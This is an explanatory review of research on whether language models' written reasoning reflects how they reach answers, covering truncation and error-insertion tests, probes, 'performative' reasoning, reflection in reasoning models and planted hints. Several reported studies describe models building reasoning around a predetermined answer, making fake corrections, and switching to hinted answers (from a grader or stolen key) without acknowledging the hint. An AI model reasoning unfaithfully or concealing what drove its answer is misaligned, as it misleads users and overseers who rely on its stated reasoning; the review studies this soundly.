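The researchers plotted how often the early answer matched the final one as the model kept more of its reasoning. They then measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer and grows as cuts change more answers. The last column of the table gives the same measure for a test that inserts a mistake into the reasoning.

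| Questions | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Area when cut short | Area with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 59% → 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

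Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models depended less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks. One likely reason is that these models can answer more questions correctly without writing out the steps.

### Inserting a mistake

In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model continues from there and gives an answer. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the edited reasoning used 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

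If the answer changes after a sentence in the reasoning is edited, that suggests the model was using the text. It isn't proof in any single case, because the model writes the rest of the reasoning afresh and could reach a different answer by chance. Rerunning the continuation from the unedited sentence would control for this.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The text may have had no influence on the answer, or the model may have processed the text closely enough to detect and correct the mistake.

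This ambiguity affects *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026). They interrupted the reasoning of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its reasoning eight times. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer on almost every problem.

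In the examples, the models correct false statements inserted into their reasoning. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original problem. In eight of the nine models, inserting a false fact also lengthened the remaining reasoning more than inserting a correct step written by another model did. For QwQ-32B, the increase was about 18% after a false fact and 8% after a correct step. If the models ignored the inserted text, we would not expect their responses to depend on whether it was true.

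The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models were well placed to notice an error. The results don't show how often the models would recover from an error on problems at the limit of their ability.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a grader model to label whether the reasoning after an inserted error explicitly recognises the error or continues as if it had never appeared. These labels can miss corrections, because the model being tested could correct an error without mentioning it.

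Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning can also affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that it made little difference to accuracy, but in the newer experiment by von Recum and colleagues, it caused the most consistent drop in accuracy of all seven changes, even though a manual check found the meaning intact. The reworded versions contained fewer expressions of doubt, and most models then continued in the same confident style and stopped sooner. A test that edits one assumption therefore needs to check what happens when the wording changes but the assumption doesn't.

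### Replacing the reasoning with filler

If a model gives the same answer after placebo text as after its own reasoning, the answer didn't depend on the content of that reasoning. If the answer changes, either the content mattered or the placebo text disrupted the model's output.

Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found that the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell slightly as the rows got longer, perhaps because the model had rarely seen text like that in training. But dots do help some other models.

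*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a much shorter placebo, replacing the whole chain with a single "...". It cites evidence that filler gives more reliable results when it doesn't repeat. But this removes the length along with the content, so it is closer to deleting the reasoning than to using a placebo of the same length.

In a hypothetical experiment, three models each list their assumptions and answer 100 questions. The experimenter then changes the text between each question and its answer, and counts how many answers differ from the originals.

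| Text before the answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same list again | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No list | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| An irrelevant list of the same length and layout | 28 | 6 | 45 |

Removing the list has the same effect on all three models, but replacing it with an irrelevant list shows how they differ. Model A does almost as badly with an irrelevant list as with none, so it depends on the content. Model B depends on having a list, but the content makes little difference. Model C does worse with an irrelevant list than with none, so the irrelevant list itself must be doing some harm.

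The experimenter can test whether the content affects model C's answers by putting half of the real assumptions back into the irrelevant list. If the number of changed answers falls from 45 to 33, the real assumptions have kept 12 answers from changing. This subtraction isn't always exact, because removing the list and replacing it may change the answers to different questions.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes something like model C. Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, the model almost always spoke, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that figure fell to 23.2%.

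Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral text of matched length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, which suggests that any disruption to the reasoning pushes the model back toward its default of always speaking. The 27.7% figure therefore doesn't show that the missing half of the reasoning had determined those decisions.

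The content of the reasoning still had an effect. Decisions changed 12.6 percentage points less often when the model kept the first half of its reasoning than when it had only filler, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The comparison covers only the first half, so the content of the full reasoning could matter more.

Leaving out the placebo can also undermine training. Mendi and Bent rewarded the model when its final decision was correct and differed from the one it made halfway through its reasoning. This did not make the model depend more on the content of its reasoning. Their explanation is that a model can earn the reward if its decision depends on some reasoning text being present, whatever the text contains.

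The content of the reasoning has a much larger effect in some systems. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in words before controlling a car or robot. When they replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the camera images the same, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Incorrect reasoning about where to drive may come close to naming the wrong manoeuvre, so the model may have done little more than copy it.

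That influence wasn't necessarily useful. Models that Lin and colleagues trained to decide first and explain afterward performed better than those that reasoned first.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through the reasoning.

If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that answer. The model may not be using this information, and its answer may not be fixed yet, since some questions make one answer likely from the start. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or in a form the probe can't detect.

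Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B:

- A probe read the activations up to a given point.
- A forced answer made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read the reasoning so far and reported which answer it had indicated, if any.

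The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could predict the model's answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually.

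The researchers call reasoning *performative* when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they divide the reasoning into segments, each 5% of its length, and track how often each method predicts the final answer. They smooth the results with a quadratic curve, find the slope for each method in each segment, and average the differences:

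$$\text{performativity} = \text{average of } \left|s_{\text{probe}} - s_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the whole chain, while the monitor's rises from 10% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.9, so the score is 0.7. If both rise from 30% to 100%, the score is 0.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
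| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was much more performative on MMLU than on GPQA-Diamond. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, whose reasoning was still substantially performative on GPQA-Diamond's harder questions.

The measure compares slopes, so it can miss a constant gap. If the probe starts 20 points ahead of the monitor and stays there, the score is 0, even though the activations reveal the answer earlier than the text does. Readers therefore need the accuracy curves as well as the score.

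In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. One question asked what the term "New World Order" means. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability the probe gave to the final answer barely changed.

Most of this text wasn't needed for the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. But the probe's early confidence can be misplaced. On a question about Python, it reached about 90% for one option before the model took into account that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer.

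Probes can also show a decision forming late. In Mendi and Bent's conversation experiment, a probe on the activations just before the reasoning was hardly better at predicting the decision than a classifier given only the words of the conversation. Its accuracy stayed near that level for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then became almost perfect at the end. But by then the model may already have written its decision in the reasoning, and the probe could be detecting that.

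### Answers that form early but can still change

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether an early answer affects the final one, using five small models and four kinds of two-choice question. They probed the activations at the last token before the reasoning began.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

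| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. The answer was also hardest to predict on this task in the other models, as one would expect if the models computed it while generating their reasoning.

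The researchers then tried to steer the model toward the opposite answer by adding the direction the probe had found to the model's activations, or subtracting it. This changed more answers than adding random directions of the same size did, so the probe's direction has some influence on the answer.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes changed to support it. One model's reasoning included the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the new answer. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the answer didn't follow from them.

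This is strong evidence that a model can build its reasoning around an answer, but it doesn't show that the model's state before the reasoning determined the answer. Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token it wrote, including the answer, so the steering could have changed the answer late in the process. Steering also rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model they tested.

Written reasoning can overturn a model's early answer, even when the model didn't need the reasoning. On anachronisms, the models barely benefited from reasoning, and a probe could predict their answers almost perfectly before they reasoned. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers.

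On the sports questions, the probe could usually predict Gemma 2 9B's final answer in advance, but replacing the model's reasoning with "..." changed 52% of a sample of correct answers. A probe can't show whether the model needed the reasoning to turn early information into an answer or whether the missing text disrupted it.

### Editing one item in a checklist

Free-form reasoning is hard to edit because it may repeat the same point several times. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used structured lists instead, which makes its experiment the closest so far to editing a listed assumption. In each of its four tasks, a fixed rule turns the list into an answer, so each edit implies exactly one new answer. In one task, the model marks each item in a chemistry grading rubric as true or false and then adds up the points. Changing one item from true to false should lower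 the grade by that item's value.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The last column is the share of cases where the answer matched the list both before and after the edit.

| Task | Matches the model's own list | Matches the edited list | Matches both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Checking a claim with yes/no questions | 85% | 60% | 50% |
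| Checking a statement against a table | 57% | 71% | 47% |
| Predicting a program's output from a trace | 66% | 27% | 24% |

Across twelve models, the average drop from the first column to the last was about 18 to 23 points in three tasks and 7 in the table task. A model's answer can therefore agree with its list without depending on it.

The models followed edits to the list most often when they needed it to reach an answer. A grade is hard to work out without adding up the rubric, but a model can predict a program's output from the code itself. Answers from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own trace of the program 74% of the time but an edited trace only 17% of the time. Ignoring a false trace may be right, since following it usually gives the wrong output for the real code, but it still shows that the trace did not determine the answer.

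Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it. This is discouraging for users who hope to fix an answer by correcting an assumption. The comparison may not be fair, though, because corrections were only possible on questions where the model's own list was wrong, and those questions are probably harder.

Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. When Somov and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to treat the list as the "ultimate truth", the share of answers that matched both times rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for checking claims.

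Having the model pass the list to a program that calculated the answer worked much better. The gap between the first and last columns fell below 3 points in most cases. The model only has to copy the list correctly, so this result doesn't show that it would rely on the list when answering by itself. The method is still more dependable for someone who wants an answer to follow from stated assumptions.

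### A test for listed assumptions

No published study seems to have fully tested whether editing an ordinary list of assumptions changes a model's answer. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) has a model list the assumptions a question requires and then sorts them into supported and unsupported ones, but it does not edit them.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) lists the assumptions in a piece of generated code, such as the choice of an outdated method for protecting passwords. When a developer changes an assumption, the system rewrites the parts of the code that depend on it. Across 180 programming tasks, these partial rewrites changed less of the code than rewriting the whole function did, but only 83.3% of the results compiled, compared with 100% for full rewrites.

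Wu didn't test whether the new code behaved as the revised assumption required. The system also extracts the assumptions from finished code and then tells the model to apply the change, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry out a revision, not whether the original list influenced the code. Most compilation failures came from changes that conflicted with code tied to another assumption, and edits to an ordinary list could have the same problem.

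A direct test could use a variation on the flight question with invented cities. A two-hour flight leaves Velm at 9:00, and the model has to say what time it will be in Tarn when it lands. The model lists "Velm and Tarn keep the same time" among its assumptions and answers 11:00. Because the cities don't exist, the model has no knowledge that would justify rejecting a different assumption. The experiment would then have four steps:

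1. Change the line to "Tarn is one hour behind Velm", which implies 10:00. Check that nothing else in the list contradicts it, and remove everything the model wrote after the list.
2. Make a second version that only rewords the line, for example "Velm and Tarn are in the same time zone", and a third that changes an irrelevant line, such as how full the plane is.
3. Have the model continue from each version several times.
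4. Count how often it gives the answer that the edited assumption implies.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar pair of edits on reasoning problems. One edit changes a value, and a program recalculates the answer. The other leaves the meaning unchanged. The test also includes problems the model originally got wrong. Leaving them out could make the results unrepresentative, since a model may use its reasoning differently on problems it can't solve.

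If $y^*$ is the answer that the edited assumption implies, the effect of the edit is

$$P(y^* \mid \text{assumption changed}) - P(y^* \mid \text{assumption reworded})$$

Suppose the experimenter edits 200 lists on different questions. The model gives the answer implied by the new assumption in 130 cases when the assumption is changed and in 14 when the original is only reworded. The effect is 65% minus 7%, or 58 percentage points. For the 70 cases where the model didn't follow the changed assumption, a grader could check whether it openly rejected the assumption or ignored it.

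With a reasoning model, the experimenter would also have to edit the hidden reasoning or switch it off, since it may already contain the answer. Many commercial systems don't let users edit the model's output. The experimenter could instead put the edited list in the user's message, but the model might then follow the list because it came from the user, even if it wouldn't rely on a list it wrote itself.

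## Do reasoning models change their answers when they reflect unprompted?

Reasoning models rarely change their first answer once they have written it. They often write "wait" or "let me check" and go over the problem again, but most of this text confirms the answer they already had. Checks made before the first answer correct more mistakes. A reflective prompt helps only if it adds something the model wouldn't do anyway, and developers now tell users of at least one model to leave such prompts out.

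### After the first answer

To measure how often reflection changes an answer, researchers need to know the answer before reflection. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for it in the chain of thought. They gave another model each problem and a line-numbered copy of the reasoning, and had it mark every line that stated a possible final answer, correct or not. People checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%.

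The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. On the flight question, a model might work out 11:00 and then write "wait, let me check". The reflection is confirmatory if the model arrives at 11:00 again and corrective if it arrives at 10:00 instead.

Researchers analysed 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open-weight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%.

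These percentages understate how often a chain's answer is corrected, because one chain can contain several reflections. The chains that people checked had about four candidate answers each, and so about three reflections. If 100 chains contain 300 reflections and three of those correct a wrong answer, only 1% of reflections are corrective, but accuracy rises by 3 points. Accuracy actually rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first and final answers, depending on the model. Text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the models' tokens. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

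Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *FoE*. They tested five models on a maths competition (AIME 2025) and on GPQA-Diamond, comparing the first full solution in each chain with the alternatives that followed. By their figures, later solutions were right in only about 1% to 8% of the cases where the first was wrong. They also found more cases of a right solution followed by a wrong one than the reverse.

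This conflicts with the net gain that Kang and colleagues found, even for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, which both teams tested. The two teams may have counted different things, since a wrong alternative does no harm if the model still gives its first answer at the end. Comparing the first answer with the final one, as Kang and colleagues did, tests more directly whether reflection helps.

### What stopping early costs

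If later reflections rarely change the answer, models might be able to skip them. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and end the reasoning there. They trained another to predict, from the question alone, whether a later correction was likely. If it was, Qwen could continue until its third candidate answer.

| Test | Accuracy with full reasoning | Stop at first answer | Stop at first or third answer | Tokens saved by stopping at first or third |
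|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 34.1% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 19.1% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 37.6% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 24.5% |

The more flexible method used about a quarter fewer tokens but raised the average share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of about a fifth. On MATH-500, stopping at the first answer more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Reflection that seldom changes an answer can still be worth the extra tokens when mistakes have serious consequences. Some of the added errors may come from the small model ending the reasoning too soon, for example by mistaking an intermediate result for an answer.

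A more selective method reduces accuracy less. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, reran models from the points where they had begun to reflect. Where the reflection had only confirmed earlier work, the choice of next word was often uncertain, and some reruns continued the solution instead of reflecting. The researchers therefore blocked the word "wait" only when a model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy.

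### Why reflections help as training data

Models trained on long, reflective chains of thought do better than those trained on shorter ones, which seems odd if the reflections fix so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues collected chains that reached the right answer and made six training sets by cutting them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the set with the least.

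They trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on each set. Average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the most reflective chains than after training on the least reflective ones, even though the most reflective set had fewer questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference, and later reflections for only 0.3.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a chain with several reflections shows the model several ways to solve the same problem. Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the models were learning to correct themselves. For about 6,000 problems, they had one chain that included a correction and another that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective chains in the training data from 0% to 100%. Whatever the mix, a right answer followed a wrong candidate answer only about 4% to 6% of the time.

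The two models compared before and after reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflections grew by 0.3 points or less.

### Repairs and doubts along the way

Counting only the changes after a model's first answer misses any mistakes it fixed earlier. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked at whole chains of thought. They used language models to split 1,260 chains into steps, usually one sentence each, and to label how each step related to earlier ones. Another model judged whether the steps in maths and science problems were correct.

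In one reasoning chain, a model calculating the weight of part of a molecule wrote "16 + 13 = 31". It then checked the calculation and correctly changed it to 16 + 29 = 45. When models explicitly corrected a step like this, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). Models checked individual steps about 19 times per chain and final answers about six times.

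The models' comments on their own work also helped predict which steps were wrong. In the three reasoning models, 78.1% of the steps they endorsed were correct, as were 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they doubted or rejected. The odds that a step was wrong were about four times as high when the model doubted or rejected it as when the model endorsed it.

A doubt can identify a likely mistake, but the model still has to find the right step. If a model redoes every doubted step and keeps the new version, accuracy on those steps improves only if the new versions are right more than 45.6% of the time. For endorsed steps, the threshold is 78.1%. Doubts therefore show where another attempt is most likely to help.

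A model may also doubt its work and do nothing about it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, usually questioned whether problems with a missing fact were solvable, but it answered most of them anyway. *AhaPro* (2026) proposes checking separately whether a change in the reasoning led to something better and whether the model then used it.

Correcting a wrong step doesn't always change the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that only 14.4% of wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% didn't contribute to any final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and the remaining 6.0% led to a right answer.

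### Changing course, with and without a cue

Sometimes a model abandons its whole approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) found such shifts in about 6.3% of more than a million chains of thought, mostly from small models that the researchers had trained to reason. The prompts already invited the models to reconsider, so these shifts weren't entirely spontaneous.

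On maths problems, their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 14.4% of chains with a shift and 32.7% of those without one. The gap shrank to about 8 points when they compared attempts at the same problem. This doesn't show that changing course caused the errors, because a model may be more likely to change course when its first approach is failing. On cryptic crosswords, chains with a shift were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference wasn't statistically reliable once they accounted for the clue and the randomness setting.

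The researchers then ran the model again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and told it to think step by step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. A second sample without the cue shouldn't raise average accuracy, so the gain isn't just luck. But the cue also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers didn't test that instruction alone.

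These counts imply that the second run fixed about 23.3% of wrong answers and broke about 22.8% of right ones. By the earlier break-even formula, this helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below

$$\frac{23.3}{23.3 + 22.8} \approx 51\%$$

The cue raised accuracy because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Correcting 43 of 62 wrong answers

A more detailed prompt can sometimes change an answer that a reasoning model would otherwise keep. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted reasoning steps into 17 kinds, four of which were forms of reflection:

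- checking for errors
- considering what would have happened under a different choice
- explaining why something went wrong
- changing strategy

After giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly checked for errors, largely by repeating their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had given a wrong first answer and failed to correct it. They cut the reasoning off just after that answer and used instructions and worked examples to prompt the other three kinds of reflection. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or about 69%.

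This success rate applies only to cases where the researchers already knew the answer was wrong, so the prompt couldn't change any right answers to wrong ones. A user who doesn't know the correct answer would have to use the prompt on both right and wrong answers.

In the study's sample of 1,000 chains on the MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1 got 963 right and 37 wrong. If the prompt corrected 69.3% of the wrong answers, it would fix about 26. That gain would disappear if the prompt also made 26 of the 963 right answers (2.7%) wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often the prompt turns right answers wrong.

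The experiment also had no second-sample control, so the models might have solved some of the 62 problems on a fresh attempt. Asking a model to explain what went wrong also implies that its answer was wrong, which was always true in this experiment. That hint alone might have been enough to fix some of the answers. Still, the result shows that these models could solve many problems on which their own checking had failed.

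The timing of a prompt may matter too. Jiang and colleagues inserted text into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal that it had made an error early on. When the model was still working on its first solution, it truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and 31.1% were refusals to correct the error, leaving about 5% for true corrections. A user who can't interrupt the reasoning can send a follow-up only after the model has finished.

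Newer models may be better at checking their own work. Chen and colleagues found that right answers were associated with more error checking in MiniMax-M2, a newer reasoning model, but not in the earlier models. Most of MiniMax-M2's reflection was still simple checking, with little explanation of why a mistake had happened.

### What developers recommend

Most of these experiments used open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, partly because researchers need access to the full chain of thought. For the newest models, much of the evidence is advice from developers, who can run large internal tests but often publish only their conclusions.

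Anthropic's advice on asking Claude to check its work has changed for at least one model. An earlier guide, *Extended thinking tips*, recommended doing so to reduce errors. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells users to remove instructions such as "double-check your answer" because, it says, Opus 5 already checks its work and the instructions "add cost without improving results".

This doesn't apply to all new models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, still recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated test criteria. The guide claims that this "catches errors reliably", especially in coding and maths, and names Opus 5 as the exception. Unlike a general request to double-check, test criteria give the model something specific to look for.

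OpenAI's advice also depends on how much reasoning the model does by default. *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to think or outline its steps when its reasoning setting is "none". The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says short prompts that describe the desired result usually work better than long ones that prescribe a process, though it still recommends including rules for checking the work.

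Users can also get more checking by raising the effort level instead of changing the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort makes Claude run more tests and double-check more before it replies. Anthropic warns in its guide to Fable 5 that higher effort can also lead to needless deliberation on routine work. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that higher effort made GPT-5.5's references easier to verify.

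A reflective prompt can fail even when the model doesn't already reflect on its own. *ReFlect* (2026) tested two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, on six kinds of task. In one condition, the models had to stop every three steps and go through a checklist that included their assumptions. They wrote more, but their answers were no better. The test was small, with 10 problems of each kind, and the checklist covered four other topics, so it is weak evidence about the effect of listing assumptions alone.

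The earlier prompt to check for missing information helped reasoning models, but the prompt to list a goal's necessary conditions did not reliably help them.

For coding, Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends checks that don't rely on the model's opinion of its own work. Users can ask to see the output of a test, or set up a script that prevents Claude from finishing until the test passes. They can also have a fresh model try to refute the result.

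## Are the assumptions a model lists the ones it relied on?

Models do not reliably list the assumptions they relied on. They sometimes leave out an influence that clearly changed their answer, although they can describe other influences fairly well, and the same is true of people. A list can also improve an answer without describing what drove the original one, so its accuracy and its effect are separate questions.

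### Accurate lists and effective lists

Suppose the user asking about the flight from Madrid mentions that a friend expects to land at 11:00. The model answers 11:00 because of that remark, and would otherwise have said 10:00. If the user asks again and requests a list of assumptions first, four results are possible.

| | The answer changes to 10:00 | The answer stays at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **The list names the friend's remark** | "I am relying on your friend's time." The model checks it and finds the mistake. | "I am relying on your friend's time." The model uses it anyway. |
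| **The list leaves it out** | "London is an hour behind Madrid." The model works out the time afresh. | "The plane leaves on time." |

Either result on the left is good enough for a user who only wants the right time. But a user deciding how far to trust the model next time needs a list from the top row, because the lists in the bottom row don't show that a friend's guess can sway the model.

In the bottom-left case, the line about London correctly explains the new answer of 10:00, but it doesn't explain why the model would have said 11:00 without a list. Experiments that edit reasoning text test only whether the text explains the answer that follows it.

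Testing the second kind requires knowing the real cause of a decision, so researchers usually introduce one, confirm that it influenced the decision, and check whether the person or model reports it.

### What people say about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported several experiments of this kind. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

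In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised how often students gave the related answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. The students usually gave other reasons for their answer, such as Tide being well known.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. On this view, people give the right reason when the real cause happens to be plausible.

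Critics replied that some of the questions were unfair. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that each participant experienced only one version of the situation, but the effect was visible only by comparing many people. Newell and Shanks (2014) argued that position may not have been the direct cause in the stockings experiment. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the last one they saw, in which case they were arguably right to deny that its position mattered.

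Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem by asking people to explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some of their reasons referred to details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, and those details can't have been why they chose the other face.

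A false explanation can still affect later judgments. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political survey, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again, their views had shifted toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people asked for supporting arguments, and it was still present a week later. These arguments changed people's views without describing where their original views came from.

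People can report their reasons more accurately under some conditions. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but had a trained interviewer help some participants describe how they made their choice. Those participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately voice thoughts they are already attending to during a task, but have more trouble explaining afterward why they did something.

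Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, while having to describe or explain their thinking improved it. Listing assumptions is closer to explaining, so asking people to do it would probably change the thinking that the list was meant to describe.

### Hints that models don't mention

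Researchers test models in a similar way by planting a hint in the prompt that could bias the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer to every example question was option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but when the researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, only one mentioned the hint.

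Newer reasoning models mention hints much more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

The table covers the five hints that added text to the question. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

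| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
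| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. A model can mention the professor's view and then present its answer as the result of its own reasoning. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet may not. A list of assumptions has the same weakness, since it can include a factor without showing how much that factor mattered.

Results also varied by model. By Sonnet's judgment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints that changed its answer, while Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7%. The number of parameters each model used per token explained little of the variation.

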